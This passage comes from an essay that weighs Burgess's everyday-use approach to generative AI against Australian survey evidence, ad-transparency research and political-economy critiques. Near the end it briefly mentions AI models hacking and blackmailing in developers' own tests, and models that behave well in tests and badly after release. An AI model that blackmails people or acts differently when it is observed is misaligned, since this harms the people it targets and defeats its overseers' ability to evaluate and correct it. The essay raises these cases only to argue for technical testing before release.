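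They couldn't tell which possibility was true because they had no access to Meta's system. Their argument relies on what seemed plausible and on what Meta tells advertisers. Independent work by Castleman and Korolova of Princeton University gives the second possibility some support by describing Meta's shift to AI-based targeting that doesn't need detailed criteria from advertisers. Burgess and a co-author, Daniel Angus, disclosed that they had advised Meta, though the paper is critical of the company.

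Donation is useful mainly because it lets researchers compare the advertisements that different people see. Meta's public Ad Library shows what advertisements say but very little about who sees them, and the explanations given to each user cover only the advertisements that user saw. A woman who never sees a job advertisement has no way of knowing that men are seeing it. Burgess and colleagues want platforms to publish both the audience an advertiser asked for and the audience the advertisement reached.

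The paper doesn't discuss AI-generated advertisements, but they would strengthen the case for donation. If a system writes a different version for each viewer, a regulator can't judge the campaign from one example, and copies from volunteers may be the only records outside the company. This is an inference from the paper, and Burgess is not known to have made the argument in print. People could donate chatbot conversations in the same way, although many would hesitate because a conversation can reveal far more about someone than an advertisement can.

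### Generative AI in academic writing

Burgess is also studying how generative AI affects her own profession. She is working with Aaron Snoswell and Kevin Witzenberger on a project about academic writing and publishing, led by Michelle Riedlinger. The team plans to examine how AI platforms change the way scholars produce, check and share knowledge. The QUT GenAI Lab announced an Australian Research Council grant for the project, which runs from 2025 to 2027 according to Witzenberger's *media* page.

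QUT's *Publications* lists an earlier, related conference paper from 2024 on generative AI in the "scholarly economy", which Burgess wrote with Riedlinger, Snoswell, Witzenberger and two others. Riedlinger and two colleagues, not including Burgess, had also studied the policies of journals and publishers on AI and authorship.

The lab's best-known finding in this area also comes from a study that Burgess did not co-author. In 2025 Snoswell, Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri, a doctoral student, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that kept appearing in scientific papers. They traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise these papers had joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase later appeared in papers from Iran, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

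Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving several models passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3 produced the nonsense phrase, but older models such as GPT-2 did not, which suggests that GPT-3 picked it up from newer or larger training data. The researchers call such errors "digital fossils". They are hard to remove, partly because companies keep so much of their training data secret that outsiders can only guess where a model learned something. The test shows that a model can reproduce the phrase, but not that AI wrote any particular paper containing it, since an author could have introduced it through a mistranslation or copied it from someone else.

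## Does the evidence on everyday use support the approach?

If Burgess's approach is right, people should fit generative AI into their existing habits and judge it by their own standards, without being captivated by it or passively accepting it. These expectations are inferred from the approach, as Burgess hasn't published them as a list of predictions. They are loose enough that almost any favorable anecdote would satisfy them, so it helps to decide in advance what would count against them. Counterevidence would include people who treat a chatbot as an oracle, can't stop using it, or accept whatever the companies give them without ever checking it.

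### Mundane and unavoidable

The closest test is Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's (2026) *You can’t put the cat back in the bag once it’s out*. This exploratory qualitative study, conducted in mid-2025, asked Australian adults what they knew about generative AI, how they used it and how they imagined its future. Nearly all participants had at least experimented with the tools, whatever their age, gender, ethnicity or location, and many used them routinely.

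The participants described generative AI as mundane software that saved time on routine tasks at home and at work. Most knew it often got things wrong and needed checking, but this didn't seem to trouble them much. They worried about scams, fake information, privacy and the loss of critical thinking. They mostly talked about deeper harms as abstract, or as something that might happen later if nobody restrained Big Tech.

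So far, these findings are very much what Burgess would expect. But the study isn't a fully independent check, because Lupton also belongs to ADM+S and has long studied how people live with digital data. The participants were also probably keener on generative AI than average. Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed the adult population a few months later for *AI Adoption in Australia* and found that fewer than half had ever deliberately used generative AI. Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's findings are therefore a better guide to users than to Australians in general.

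The participants also felt powerless to avoid generative AI now that Big Tech, and in some cases employers and educational institutions, were so determined to promote it.

The participants seem to have had a fair amount of say over how they used generative AI and much less over whether they used it. Someone whose employer puts a chatbot into the office email program can ignore its drafts, but probably can't get rid of it. A defender of Burgess could say that people who can't refuse a tool still decide what to use it for and when to double-check it, and that the framework requires only that users have agency within constraints. But almost any finding would meet that requirement, as long as people were doing something, so it is more useful to ask what their agency covers than whether they have any.

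They may have been too pessimistic about some of this. Spina, in *I don't want AI in my online search*, explains that every search engine uses AI of some kind, but some providers let people switch off the generated answers. People have to know that option exists to use it. In Herrington and colleagues' survey, 64.5 per cent of those who had never used generative AI expected not to use it at all in the following year. This group, about a third of Australian adults, evidently thought they could avoid using a chatbot, if not the AI inside other products.

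The combination of boredom and resignation poses another problem for Burgess. She has warned that awe makes a technology seem beyond ordinary influence, which suggests that people who lose their awe should feel more able to influence it. Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's participants weren't awed but still felt powerless, likely because companies and employers made the decisions, and a worker's loss of awe doesn't change those. This explanation goes beyond the study's findings, and one exploratory study can't settle it. But if it is right, taking the magic out of AI won't by itself give people much more control over it.

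### Habits and standards

There is good evidence that people fit generative AI into existing habits. Herrington and colleagues surveyed users and found that looking up facts was the most frequent activity both at home and in work or study, followed by writing things such as emails. At home, 45 per cent of users had asked for a recipe. Asked to choose among six analogies for their dealings with generative AI, 47.1 per cent of users chose "information resource", 21.2 per cent "personal assistant" and only 6.9 per cent "friend or confidante". A few wrote their own answers, including "Nemesis" and "An unpleasant necessity these days", and eight people wrote "Enemy".

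Fitting a tool into a habit can still change the habit. People who use AI for information say they use search engines less, according to a Reuters Institute survey summarised in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). News habits have changed less so far. *DNR 2026* (University of Canberra, 2026), which covers the Australian part of a yearly news survey, found that 9 per cent of Australians use chatbots for news. They mainly used them to summarise stories and follow them up, alongside other sources.

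People also apply their own standards to generative AI. Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Time, emotions and moral judgements*, held focus groups with 79 students at four Australian universities. The students wanted their work to come from themselves, resisted becoming dependent on generative AI, and made moral judgements about its use. Among the Reuters Institute's respondents, only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19 per cent with news made by AI under some human oversight.

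This kind of criticism began early. Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in the public eye*, analysed 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023. They were studying "ordinary ethics", an anthropologist's term for how people work out right and wrong in daily life, as opposed to the rules that philosophers and lawyers propose. They sorted the tweets into five topics, two of them critical. "Ethics" covered issues scholars were already discussing, such as fairness and transparency, and "Concerns" covered what ChatGPT could generate.

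Cohen and colleagues also found that the AI ethics community had influenced the discussion, so people probably took some of the standards by which they judged ChatGPT from experts. That isn't a serious problem for Burgess, since vernacular knowledge has always borrowed from official knowledge, but it means that large-scale criticism may help ordinary users to be critical. The people tweeting about ChatGPT in its first months were hardly typical of the public, and tweets record what people said about the system more than what they did with it. The study is still useful as history because it shows that users were arguing about ChatGPT well before it became mundane.

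The feeling of powerlessness predates the widespread use of generative AI. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 British study in which most respondents felt unable to influence the direction of AI and blamed the dominance of companies or governments. That feeling seems to have persisted after several years of using generative AI.

Some people are captivated by chatbots. *Understanding Australians' reactions to Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the research company Verian, covers companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. More than a quarter of respondents who used these apps felt the apps had pushed them towards emotional dependence. Companion apps are a small part of everyday use, and most people's relationship with a chatbot is nothing like this. But an average across many bored users and a few dependent ones could easily hide the people most at risk.

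### Trust without much checking

The most recent evidence fits less well with the idea that users are active. University of Canberra researchers surveyed 2,000 Australian adults in August and September 2026 and found that 51 per cent used AI tools at least weekly and 28 per cent daily, while only 34 per cent trusted ChatGPT. At least 17 per cent of adults therefore use AI tools every week without trusting the best-known one, although some of them may trust a competitor. This is a good sign that people don't need to be captivated by AI tools to use them.

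But 76 per cent of respondents had recently mistaken AI-made content for real content and only later learned the truth, and few checked labels or independent sources. The true share is probably higher, because people can't report fakes they still believe are real. A high share doesn't mean people are usually fooled, since someone fooled by one picture among many in a month would still count.

Checking everything would also be unreasonable. Someone who wants a joke birthday poem has no reason to consult an independent source, and a person who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may sensibly check its answer about a drug dose but ignore its mistakes about football. Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's untroubled participants may have been making this sort of judgement. It is harder to make about AI-made content in a social media feed, because people have to suspect that the content is AI-made before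 they can decide whether that matters.

Labels may not help much yet. Simon (2026) reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 24 per cent of respondents across the nine countries in the Reuters Institute's survey had seen a label on AI-made content in the previous week. A watermark that only software can read is even less useful to people who don't suspect that content is AI-made. So the Canberra results support Burgess's view that people aren't under a spell, but they give much less support to any hope that ordinary users will protect themselves.

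### Why the Australian surveys disagree

Herrington and colleagues at the Australian National University (ANU) produced their report in partnership with Google. The university publicised it in July 2026 under the headline *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI*. The exact figure was 48.6 per cent, slightly below the 51 per cent who used AI tools weekly in the Canberra survey. The real gap is wider, because the ANU figure includes everyone who had ever used generative AI, not only weekly users.

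The ANU survey allows a rough comparison. About 52 per cent of the generative AI users surveyed seem to have used it at home at least weekly, which is 25 per cent of all adults. Some of the others will have used it weekly at work or for study, so total weekly use must have been between 25 and 49 per cent.

Dates probably explain much of the difference. The ANU survey ran from 8 to 19 October 2025, some ten months before Canberra's, and use was growing quickly. In six other countries, weekly use rose from 18 to 34 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and Abu-Fadel gives a figure of 51 per cent for 2026. If Australia followed a similar path, the two surveys are quite compatible. (The six countries didn't include Australia, which appears among the nine in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*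 (2026).)

The survey results also depend on how the questions were worded. The ANU researchers asked only about "deliberate use" and told respondents to exclude products with generative AI embedded in them. Canberra's figures are for "AI tools", which respondents could interpret more broadly. Verian also asked about AI tools, over a whole year, and found that three quarters of Australians had used them.

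Sampling is a less likely explanation. The ANU survey had 3,577 respondents from an online panel, weighted to match the population by age, sex, education and employment. With samples of this size, chance should move the results by only about two percentage points. Differences in who joins a survey panel could matter more, and weighting can't correct for some of them, such as an unusual liking for computers.

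All these averages hide large differences by age and occupation. More than seven in ten Australians under 35 had used generative AI in the ANU survey, compared with 12.3 per cent of those aged 75 and over. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2025) found that 67.9 per cent of professionals used it, but only 26.7 per cent of machinery operators. The old complaint that "everyday" is vague therefore has some force, because everyday life gives a lawyer and a forklift driver very different chances to learn what AI can do.

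Herrington and colleagues treat such gaps mainly as a risk to equal opportunity, and recommend training. That is reasonable, but Google sells generative AI and would benefit if more people used it. Burgess's approach is useful here because it would prompt a researcher to ask whether non-users lack skills or have considered AI and decided against it. Only 26.5 per cent of the non-users who disliked generative AI expected to start using it.

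### What users can't see

Non-users also come into contact with generative AI. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 57 per cent of respondents had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, often because a search engine displayed them. Herrington and colleagues asked people whether they noticed when they were dealing with embedded AI. Of those who had used generative AI deliberately, 72.8 per cent said yes, but only 37.8 per cent of the others did. Interviews about people's AI use will reveal little about the AI they don't notice. Simon has pointed out that public institutions may also make decisions about AI that affect people who never use it.

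A user could be active, critical and happy with a chatbot without learning who owns AI, who profits from it and who depends on whom. Poell (2025) directs attention to this political economy of AI in *Three Challenges for Media and Communication Studies in the Age of AI*. Large American and Chinese companies own the cloud infrastructure that developers need to train and run big models, and every developer who rents it adds to their dominance, including developers who compete with them.

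Poell also considers public and non-profit alternatives, and favours smaller models with local roots and carefully chosen data, while recognising that they are hard to scale up. This is another limit of studying use, because researchers can only record how people choose among the products on offer. People can't choose a public chatbot that nobody has had the money to build, so researchers could mistake a lack of options for a preference.

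AI's environmental impact is another example. An ADM+S study at UNSW found that many Australians knew about this impact but few had thought about how their own use contributed to it (ADM+S Centre, *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs*, 2026). This finding is useful because people are unlikely to change a habit they don't connect with a problem. But this kind of study can't measure how much water a data centre uses. Researchers need meter readings or company records for that.

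Some technical risks arise before a system has any users. For example, customers' good sense could not have prevented the hacking and blackmail incidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

Autonomous agents make this problem worse, because even the person who gave the instruction doesn't see many of the steps. Abu-Fadel reports that 67 per cent of respondents had not used an agent in the past week, but other people's agents can still email them, reject their applications or attack their bank. The Uber drivers in *Everyday Data Cultures* learned from repeated rides, but nobody can learn that way about a rare and very serious failure, because the first case may already do the damage. This is an inference from the book's examples, not an argument the book makes.

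### How far the reply succeeds

Burgess and colleagues could reply that sociotechnical research has always covered companies, infrastructure and rules as well as users. They could cite the Senate submission and the study of Facebook advertisements as examples.

This answers Poell well. A researcher can study a cloud contract or a government's purchasing decisions with much the same curiosity as a household's use of a chatbot, and the two kinds of study can inform each other. Poell doesn't really disagree and has also called for close studies of how people in different places develop and use generative AI. Like Burgess, Poell complains that grand talk about artificial general intelligence obscures what these people are doing.

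The reply is only partly successful for risks that arise in a model's development. Social researchers could find out who in a company has the authority to delay a release, whether bad test results reach that person and what happens to employees who object. These questions are important, and engineers may be badly placed to ask them. But a company could have excellent procedures and still release a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Someone has to experiment on the model or examine its internal workings to find that out before release. Sociotechnical researchers can insist that the company does this work and criticise how it does it, but interviews and donated data cannot replace it.

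But the reply widens the approach to include data centres, laboratories and law, so evidence that people use chatbots sensibly supports only one part of it. The advice to start from what people do with a technology then needs an exception for systems that can do serious harm before the public has used them.
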